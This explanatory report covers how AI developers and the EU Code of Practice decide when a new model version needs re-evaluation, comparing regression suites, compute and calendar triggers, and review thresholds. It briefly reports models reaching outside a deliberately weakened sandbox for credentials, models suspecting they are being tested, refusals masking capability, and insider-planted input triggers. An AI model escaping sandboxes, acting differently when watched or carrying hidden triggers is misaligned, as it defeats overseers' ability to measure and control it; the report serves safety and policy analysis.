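# Rerunning safety and capability evaluations to decide when an AI model needs a fresh review

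## Why a safety review applies to one version of a model

Before releasing a large AI model, companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether it deceives its users or oversteps its instructions. They keep changing the model after these tests. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and its successor less than ten weeks later, on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

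A thorough safety assessment requires outside experts and trials with human participants, and developers do not repeat all of it for every version of a model. Instead, they rerun a fixed set of mostly automated tests and compare the new scores with the old. Software engineers test ordinary programs the same way and call such a set of tests a regression suite. AI developers use the scores to help decide whether the earlier safety review still applies or the model needs a new one.

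### Weights and checkpoints

A language model's behavior comes almost entirely from a long list of numbers called weights. The program turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. Training sets the weights automatically. In the first stage, pretraining, an algorithm runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, measures how badly it predicted each next fragment, and adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have improved the prediction. The resulting model has learned a lot about chemistry, code and many other subjects, but it is a poor assistant.

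Post-training adjusts the weights again toward other goals, such as solving tasks, answering helpfully and refusing certain requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says the goal of post-training was an assistant whose behavior fits the company's "constitution", a public statement of the values it wants Claude to hold.

During training, developers save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. The candidate is the checkpoint a developer proposes to deploy. The developer compares it with the reference model, which is the last version to pass a full review.

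The same weights in a model serve many purposes, so training meant to improve coding can also change how the model handles a suspicious request. Engineers cannot isolate the weights responsible for knowledge of virology, or for honesty, and freeze them while training the rest. A test measures how one checkpoint responded to one set of inputs. Applying the result to another checkpoint assumes that the training in between did not change the relevant behavior, and the old test provides no evidence for that assumption.

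Even within a single release, developers rely on test results from one version of a model to judge another. Anthropic ran its AI research tests for Opus 5 on an earlier snapshot, which it judged representative of the final model. That may well be right, but such judgments can be wrong. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi describes a case from November 2026 in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version erred on the side of caution, but in other cases the released model could be stronger than the version tested.

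A model's behavior also depends on more than its weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Developers can also change behavior through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic used system prompt changes to address most of the child-safety issues it found in the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and left retraining for later releases. Readers therefore can't learn much from a score unless they know which weights and safeguards produced it.

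### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures what a model can do in a harmful domain. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions that include images. Anthropic reported a score of 0.59 for Opus 5, compared with 0.47 for its predecessor Opus 4.8 and an average of 0.221 for human experts.

An alignment evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In one such evaluation, Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos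 5.2 in 3.1%. Using the Mythos 5 result as an estimate for Mythos 5.2 would have overstated the rate by a factor of more than ten.

Over the same months the models became more capable, so capability and behavior can change in different directions from one version to the next. Testers also need different conditions to measure the two. For capability, they look for the most the model could do for any user. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 on biology, it ran the automated tests on several snapshots and reported the highest score. For alignment, they want to know how the version people will use will behave in situations like the ones it will meet.

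### Getting a model to show its full ability

A capability score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because the model may fail a task that it could have done with better prompts, better tools or more computing time. Testers try to close the gap between the score and the model's actual ability by improving these, and sometimes by training the model further. They call this work elicitation.

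ExploitBench tests how far a model can get in turning 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic ran it on Opus 5 in two ways. With one uninterrupted attempt, the model reached an average of 9.62 of the benchmark's 16 steps. When the testing software prompted the model to keep trying each time it stopped early, the average rose to 10.14. The gain is modest, but it came from one simple change. Developers sometimes miss such changes. In a 2024 account of its own compliance, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling several answers and keeping the best. It believed the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low.

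Refusals cause a larger distortion. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens will do badly on a pathogen test whatever it knows, but someone could later get at that knowledge by talking the model out of refusing, or by stealing the weights and training the refusals away. Developers therefore also test a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals were lowering scores in expert testing and in the automated tests on known biological weapons. Several of the biology scores it reported for the release came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot rather than the released model. Even that snapshot occasionally refused, though Anthropic judged that the remaining refusals did not much affect its conclusions.

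### What goes into a full review

A full review is a complete risk assessment that ends in a recorded decision by the people responsible for deployment. Test scores are one input. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also had experts in biological and chemical defense try to plan catastrophic attacks with the model and rate how much it helped on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic ran uplift trials, which measure how much access to a model improves people's performance. Separately, five biologists with doctorates each worked with a language model specialist for 16 hours on a defense against an engineered crop disease. Outside organizations also tested the model, and their findings informed the launch decision.

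Reviewers' judgment can override test scores. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated biology tests, and slightly better on some. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was weaker in biology, partly because of an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 tried twice, producing 17 unranked designs the first time and none the second, after long spells of checking its own work. Three runs are weak evidence for ranking the models, and the two Opus 5 runs didn't use the released version. But they revealed a weakness that short, well-defined tests had missed.

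The developer makes the decision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that developers separate the staff who assess a model from the staff who build it, and make clear who is accountable for acting on the results. Anthropic bases its final determination on the candidate model's capabilities and the trend across earlier checkpoints. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from its management, has also had the power to request outside review of the company's risk reports. Outside reviewers do not always agree with the developer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the nonprofit METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning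 threshold.

Three kinds of document record this. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* defines system cards as technical reports on how developers build, evaluate and deploy AI systems. Anthropic publishes one with each release. A risk report covers all of the company's models at once and weighs their capabilities against the protections around them. Anthropic published one in February 2026 and another in August. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risk, recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each level of capability, which is close to a safety case. Anthropic offers this as advice to the industry and says it cannot commit to following it alone.

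Each new system card states how the model changes the latest risk report, if it does. thezvi likes the format but worries that a developer will rely on an old argument for too long by dismissing each small change in turn. The report's conclusion can also change for reasons that have little to do with the new model. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity tests.

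### Alarm and reassurance

A developer that reruns its tests on a candidate model can treat a jump in scores as a reason to start a full review, or take steady scores to mean that the earlier review still covers the new version. The Frontier Model Forum describes the second use as an established practice. A developer may argue that a new model is less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or that it is about as capable as a model made safe by safeguards that the new one will share.

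A regression suite has to catch many more of the dangerous versions to provide reassurance than to provide a useful alarm. In an invented example, 100 of every 1,000 new versions have become dangerous in a way that a full review would catch. The suite flags 60 of those 100, along with 45 of the 900 harmless versions. Among the 105 flagged versions, 57% are dangerous, so an alarm is well worth following up. But 40 of the 895 versions that pass are also dangerous, so a clean result only cuts the risk from 10% to about 4.5%, which is little comfort if the harm would be a catastrophe. To bring that figure below 1% at the same rate of false alarms, the suite would have to catch at least 92 of the 100 dangerous versions. A clean result leaves the risk roughly unchanged for any kind of danger the tests do not cover.

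A test can also stop providing reassurance about safety even though it still produces scores. Anthropic used to treat failure on a set of automated research tasks as evidence that a model could not speed up AI research very much. Opus 5 passed the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks. Anthropic still publishes the scores to compare models, but no longer relies on them to show that a model falls below the company's risk threshold.

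Uncertainty in the measurement also makes a result more useful for raising concern than for ruling it out. Part of Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. For Mythos 5.2, thezvi reports an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. That estimate is high enough to raise concern, but it is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold, because the interval includes 2. thezvi argues that Anthropic should have treated the threshold as reached. Anthropic's system card put the model below it, but a day after the release, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In February 2026, Anthropic had already written that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult".

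### How a new version can differ from the reviewed one

Safety regressions between versions are most commonly a side effect of training. When Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, the newer model did better on most alignment measures, but an attacker could mislead it somewhat more easily with a harmful system prompt or by writing the start of its answer. These regressions were unintended, and Anthropic found them because it had tests for them.

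A model may also act differently during testing. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated. Help Net Security reports that, according to Anthropic, this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. An alignment score can therefore improve partly because a model has become better at recognizing tests, and not only because it behaves better.

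The remaining cause is deliberate tampering by someone with access to training. For the most capable systems, Anthropic recommends that developers guard against unauthorized changes to models and restrict every insider, including the chief executive. An insider could train a model to misbehave only on an input they choose. If the regression suite doesn't include that input, the altered checkpoint could score the same as a clean one.

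## When developers' own frameworks require new tests

The largest AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. The frameworks include re-evaluation triggers, which are conditions that require the company to test or review a model again, such as a gain in capability or the passing of a set period. To apply a trigger, staff need to know what to measure, which earlier model to compare the result with, who judges the comparison and what happens next. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answer these questions differently, and Anthropic has changed its answer twice since 2023.

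### Anthropic's early triggers: computing power and the calendar

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to test its models for dangerous capabilities each time their effective compute grew fourfold, even partway through a training run. It also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from later training and better tools. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

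Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would have needed to train an equally able model with its older methods. Its growth is the increase in computing used multiplied by the gain in the efficiency of the training methods. In an invented example, the reference model took 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Its successor takes 2 × 10²⁶, with methods that are 2.5 times as efficient. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 2 × 2.5 = 5, so new tests are due. If the methods were only 1.5 times as efficient, the factor would be 3 and the developer could wait. A developer can get the amount of computing from its training logs but has to estimate the gain in efficiency, for example by comparing how much computing the old and new methods need to reach the same performance.

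Anthropic combined the fourfold interval with a sixfold safety margin. It aimed to design its tests so that a model would trigger an alarm when its effective compute was still one-sixth of the dangerous level. If a model narrowly missed the alarm in one round, its effective compute would have grown fourfold by the next round and would still be below the dangerous level.

This works only if ability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and the developer can tell how far away the dangerous level is. In its 2024 account of its compliance, Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not confidently predict this margin, and that it had not designed the tests in one domain to establish one. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly. That may not continue. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations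 of its misalignment analysis that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped the fixed margin and kept the fourfold trigger. It replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated post-training improvements. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. It had also finished its most recent round three days late, having used the extra time to improve elicitation.

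Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, kept the same procedure. Staff first ran a light, mostly automated evaluation to find out whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through comprehensive testing. A model qualified if automated tests in the risky domains indicated a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months of post-training improvements had built up. Anthropic counted these improvements in calendar time because it had no good way to measure their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order comprehensive testing at any time. If the model didn't qualify, the policy required no further tests. If it did, Anthropic had to make a positive case that the model was far enough below each dangerous capability level, or strengthen its safeguards.

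In a footnote to its current policy, Anthropic gives an example of a year of ordinary progress in which computing and efficiency each triple, so effective compute rises ninefold. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes about seven and a half months. The time limit would therefore have required new tests first under either rule, so the 2024 change to a longer interval halved how often Anthropic had to run them. If progress doubled in speed, which Anthropic equates with an 81-fold rise in one year, effective compute would rise fourfold in less than four months, and the compute trigger would come well before the six-month one.

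### Anthropic's rules since February 2026

Version 3 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, drops the fourfold rule and instead requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with capability and alignment evaluations for each model it covers. The report covers all public models, as well as internal models that could pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Those internal models include, at a minimum, any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

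Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. The second is when it finds that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. In the second case, it has 30 days from the finding to publish. The analysis can appear in a system card.

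The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly". Anthropic's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision. They have to approve it only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already create.

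The deadlines leave some gaps. The 30 days start when Anthropic concludes that an internal model is riskier, and staff may have been using the model for some time by then. A Risk Report can also describe the company's models as of a cutoff date up to 30 days before publication. A model released just after the cutoff could wait about seven months to appear in the next report. Until then, the public would have to rely on the model's system card.

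Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, ending with version 3.4 on July 8. That version appears to have remained in force into the autumn, since the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August Risk Report when Zinner (2026) checked it in mid-November for *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes another rule, which chief executive Dario Amodei announced on November 30. For the first 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at developing future models. The delay gives staff time to test the model, but someone still has to judge whether it advances the frontier.

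### Google's change assessments and alert thresholds

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, has two types of testing. The more thorough is a "critical capability assessment", which Google carries out before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company. It uses tests based on specific threats to find out how close the model is to a critical capability level. Google defines these levels as the minimum abilities a model would need to create a heightened risk of severe harm through a particular route, such as a cyberattack. In April 2026, Google added "tracked" levels for significant risks that could appear at lower capability.

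The lighter one is a "material capability change assessment". When Google finishes a round of post-training, it checks whether the resulting checkpoint has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance. Staff look at the model's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks. They may also run light versions of the threat-based tests to confirm the model remains below the critical and tracked levels.

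Google repeats the full assessment on a later version only if the model has gained materially in capability and Google believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. The second condition makes the decision depend on the earlier argument for safety. For example, if Google had accepted one model because it was too weak at biology to help an attacker, and another because it had strong safeguards against biological misuse, a modest gain in biology could undo the first argument and leave the second largely intact. A gain in translation would probably affect neither argument.

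Staff compare each new checkpoint with the last one that went through the full assessment, no matter how many versions came between them. Five updates that each raise a score by 8% raise it by 47% in total, but a developer that compared each version only with the previous one might never see a gain large enough to act on.

Google also sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, so that it has warning when a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds serve the same purpose as Anthropic's old sixfold margin, but Google doesn't fix the distance in advance. It can base an alert threshold on expert opinion and other information as well as scores, and it may test more often or move the threshold if progress speeds up.

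When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger safeguards. If Google decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible when a test has turned out to be easier than the dangerous task it represents. But it also lets Google raise a threshold after a model has reached it, and outsiders would need to see the reasoning to judge whether the change was justified.

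The rule for later versions applies to external releases. Google can also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds that the remaining risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a critical level.

### OpenAI's covered deployments

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, dates from April 2025. It concerns biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, with a "High" and a "Critical" threshold in each area. OpenAI applies the framework to any new or updated deployment that has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks its existing safeguards report doesn't address. It gives four examples:

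- every frontier model that it plans to release externally;
- any agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks with some independence, that substantially extends the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it;
- any significant change in how an existing model is available, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights, that makes the earlier reports on it no longer reasonably applicable;
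- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability".

In the third example, OpenAI may have to assess the model again even though its weights have not changed, because customers could train away its refusals.

For the fourth, OpenAI presumes that small changes are harmless. If a model fell below the High threshold, versions of it that OpenAI fine-tunes, distills or compresses by storing the weights less precisely will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, settles ambiguous cases.

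Every covered model goes through a set of automated tests before deployment. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level. Staff compile the results into a report for the advisory group. The group can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold and needs the matching safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or laboratory studies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

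OpenAI's reason for relying on automated tests also points to a weakness in compute triggers. It wrote that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less additional training than before, which let it release better models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, with periodic deep dives to check that they were still accurate. If a short round of training can produce a large gain, a developer that waits for a fourfold rise in compute before retesting may miss it.

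In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also had not yet specified the safeguards that a Critical model would need. It expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

### Fixed numbers and judgment

It's easier to see that a company has broken its own rule when the rule includes a number. Anthropic could report in 2024 that its tests were three days late because its policy had set a three-month deadline. It's much harder to show that a company was late in deciding that a model was "significantly more capable".

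Smaller developers have chosen other triggers. In its 2024 safety framework, the South Korean internet company Naver planned to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance grew sixfold. The same year, Magic, an American startup that builds coding models, planned to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming benchmark. An outsider could easily check a trigger like Magic's, but a coding score is a poor guide to what a model knows about pathogens.

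Anthropic's experience is the best evidence against fixed numbers, although the company was explaining why it had loosened its own rules. Tests and elicitation methods went out of date faster than the policy did, and frequent deadlines led to rushed work. These are good reasons not to run comprehensive tests every three months, but much weaker reasons against running a cheap automated set on that schedule and the expensive tests less often.

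Anthropic's broader reason for version 3 was competition. If one careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections could set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is about what a developer should do after it finds a danger, and it gives no reason to look for dangers less often.

Some critics think the flexibility leaves little to rely on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic can change the document at any time, so the central principle is trust. He calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also relays another critic's point that if Anthropic doesn't trust itself to measure the capabilities that might trigger a pause, that is already a warning sign.

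Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic gave a partial answer in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the release. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but noted that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. He is right that the old triggers never strongly bound the company. But if a company has to rewrite a numerical rule in public to escape it, people can at least see the change.

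Numerical thresholds also require judgment. The doubling in Anthropic's threshold for AI research counts only if automating that research plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

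Anthropic's August Risk Report put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR had access to the private version and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. That is so close to the threshold that small choices of method could determine whether the result falls above or below it. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations still leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

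The securities filing in which Anthropic declared the threshold met doesn't identify the future models it relied on, or give the size or timing of the acceleration the company expects from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast. Still, there is a good reason to let forecasts count. Anthropic disclosed in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to recognize a significant acceleration in its development until after it had happened, and a trigger that waits for measured results would repeat that mistake.

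It is also unclear what the declaration obliges Anthropic to do. Its policy requires at least one full external review of any Risk Report that covers a model crossing this threshold and that omits information outsiders would need to judge the risk. Because Anthropic did not consider Mythos 5.2 itself to have met the threshold, the rule may not yet apply. The company said it was evaluating the implications.

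Anthropic plans to have an outside reviewer check, about once a year, whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The reviewer could easily confirm that a Risk Report came out on time, but wouldn't assess whether Anthropic was right to decide that a particular model needed no extra analysis. According to GovAI, lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have used the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for regulation. Companies can't rewrite those laws as they can their own policies.

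### Testing to find out whether tests are due

A developer that retests only its more capable models must first measure their capability to know which ones to retest. That first measurement can be much cheaper than the retest. Doctors similarly use cheap screening tests to decide which patients need expensive ones. Deciding when to retest based on the date or the amount of computing used in training requires no testing.

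The approach fails when the quick measurement doesn't track the dangerous ability. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a large collection of laboratory protocols. The model stays the same size and its mathematics and coding scores barely change, but it becomes much better at helping someone grow a pathogen. Google's staff might catch the change by considering where the model came from or by running the light biology tests, but Google says only that it "may" run those tests. OpenAI's presumption that small updates are harmless creates a similar problem. Almost by definition, staff will not predict an "unexpectedly significant" gain, so they need test results to learn that the update is covered.

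The simplest solution is to run the automated dangerous-capability evaluations on every candidate and use human judgment only to interpret the scores. This takes modest effort because the tests are automated. But the tests may understate a model's ability, so OpenAI watches for new elicitation techniques that would justify testing again. A model can become more dangerous months after release if someone finds a better way to use it. Anthropic's old six-month trigger allowed for this by counting improvements in elicitation as well as further training.

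### When only the alignment changes

Most of these triggers depend on what a model can do, so they could miss a new version that is as capable as the last one but more likely to deceive its users or ignore its instructions.

Google's two-part condition handles this case badly. Google may accept the risk of a model that has reached the tracked level for AI research and misalignment because it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. If a later version developed those tendencies, that reason would no longer hold. But Google repeats the full assessment only if capability has also risen, and here it has not. Google's monitoring after release might reveal the problem, but only once people were using the new version.

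OpenAI's framework has a similar gap. OpenAI can argue that a model is safe partly by showing that it has few signs of deception or scheming, but the framework's description of which incremental updates need review covers only capability. OpenAI does promise to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. Finding that evidence before release requires repeating the alignment evaluations on the new version.

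Anthropic's rules require it to publish an extra analysis of a public model only if the model is more capable. For an internal model, the test is whether it could pose significantly greater risk, so worse behavior alone could be enough. The rules probably differ because Anthropic expects misalignment to do the most damage in internal models, which could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence about their safety. But if a later Mythos model went back to reaching outside its sandbox as often as Mythos 5.1 did, with no gain in capability, the rule for public models would not require an extra analysis.

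Anthropic's regular Risk Reports partly fill this gap. Each must include alignment evaluations of every public model, whether or not anyone suspects a change. Neither Google's conditions for reassessing a model nor OpenAI's list of covered deployments includes a fixed interval. Still, the six months between reports is a long time when new versions come out less than ten weeks apart.

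## When the law requires new tests

The European Union, California and New York each have laws on new versions of AI models. The EU's rules are the most detailed. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, mass manipulation and loss of control over a model. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (July 2025), describes how a company can do this.

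Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance some other way, and according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, the Code informs how the European Commission judges their alternatives.

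The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, a year after they took effect. It can demand information, test a model itself, require new safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, and have a model withdrawn. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with companies as the "first tool of choice", to be used before its formal powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Some concerned independent testing and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments in 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI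 systems to December 2027 at the earliest. Enforcement against model providers still began on schedule.

### Light evaluations and full assessments

Like the companies' own frameworks, the Code has a light level of testing and a thorough one. Signatories run light evaluations, which can be fully automated, at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. They choose these points and justify them in a written framework. A trigger point can depend on time, training compute, the stage of development, who has access to the model, how much compute it uses to answer, or its "affordances", meaning the tools and systems it can reach. The Code doesn't set numbers for trigger points. Anthropic's old fourfold rule would probably have qualified, and so would a rule to test every checkpoint that comes out of post-training.

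The thorough level is a full risk assessment in four steps. The company identifies the systemic risks, analyzes each one, decides whether the risks are acceptable, and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. The decision must include a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests failed to bring out its full ability, or people find ways around the safeguards. The Code requires only that this margin be "appropriate", though Anthropic once set its own at a factor of six.

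Signatories must complete this assessment before they first put a model on the market. They record it in a Model Report for the AI Office, where they explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. This means each company sets some of its own re-evaluation triggers in advance. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because the model can't plan a cyberattack without expert help, it should list evidence of unaided planning as a reason to re-evaluate the model.

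A signatory must repeat the assessment and update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- one of the conditions listed in the report has come true;
- the model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed materially or will do so, for instance through more post-training, new tools or more computing time per answer;
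- people are using the model in materially different ways, or companies are building it into different products;
- the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new findings or better test methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

Because the second example includes tendencies, the Code covers changes in a model's alignment even when its capabilities stay the same. Google's and OpenAI's voluntary frameworks largely don't cover such changes. Under the last example, a company may have to review a model again even though the model hasn't changed.

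The AI Office has also been advising signatories on how to watch for changes in use. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the office told them at a meeting on July 17, 2026, that studying how people use a model can be part of their monitoring after release and inform the risk assessment.

If a company discovers a problem in a model that is already on the market, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. But if the company causes the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must finish both the assessment and the updated report before it releases the change. Suppose a developer gives an existing model a tool for running code on remote computers, and its staff conclude that this undermines the old argument about cyberattacks. The developer must then complete the assessment and update the report before making the tool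 available to customers.

The developer doesn't have to wait for the AI Office's approval. It must send the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, and can sometimes take up to 15 business days longer if it provides an interim report. So customers could be using the new version of the model before any official has read the updated report.

This leaves the company to decide whether a change is material. The Code tries to keep that decision away from the people who most want to ship the product. A company can comply, for example, by giving responsibility for risk assessments to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development. Companies have evidently found this division of responsibilities hard to interpret. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, focuses on this measure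 as the one most in need of clarification.

### The six-month update

The Code also requires signatories to give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each of their most capable models on the market. Each update must be based on another full assessment, which can reuse any parts of the earlier one that are still appropriate. Signatories can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model for every systemic risk they have identified.

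The main objection to fixed schedules is that they require testing even when there is nothing new to learn. Anthropic made this argument when it gave up testing every three months. Two complete rounds a year would also occupy a testing team for at least eight working weeks, because the Code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. However, Anthropic was objecting to an interval half as long as the Code's, and its current policy sets a deadline similar to the Code's for its Risk Reports.

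A fixed date is useful because it doesn't depend on the company noticing a problem. The first exception applies only if nothing has changed since the last report, so the developer has to consider all its small updates together. A regular report also gives the AI Office information even when the company thinks nothing is wrong. GovAI finds that regulators can see little of how companies monitor and respond to signs of biological risk, before or after release.

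The calendar rule may rarely affect the companies that release models fastest. If a developer releases a more capable model every ten weeks, each one gets its own report at launch, and the older ones soon stop being among the developer's most capable. The rule matters more for a company that keeps one flagship model on the market for a year and repeatedly adjusts it.

### A regression test written into the Code

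The "similarly safe or safer" rule is essentially a regression test with legal consequences. A company compares a candidate with a "safe reference model" on each systemic risk separately. To qualify as the reference, a model must either have passed a full assessment whose report the AI Office has received, or have been on the market before the Code was published. The company must also know the model well, which the Code assumes if the company built it, and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

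The older models are a weak point because they can serve as references without having gone through the Code's full assessment. It is also unclear whether a model that qualified as similarly safe can become the reference for the next one. If it can, small increases could add up unnoticed. Google's choice of reference model avoids this risk.

The candidate has to meet three conditions:

1. The company has looked for ways the candidate could cause the harm in question, and foresees none that are materially different from those for the reference model.
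2. On relevant, up-to-date and "light-weight" benchmarks, the candidate scores no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
3. The company knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to suspect one.

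The developer must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model. This keeps it from benefiting from a noisy test. Suppose both models score 41%, but the measurements are so imprecise that the candidate could really be three points better. If three points would matter, the developer needs either a more precise test or a candidate that scores clearly lower.

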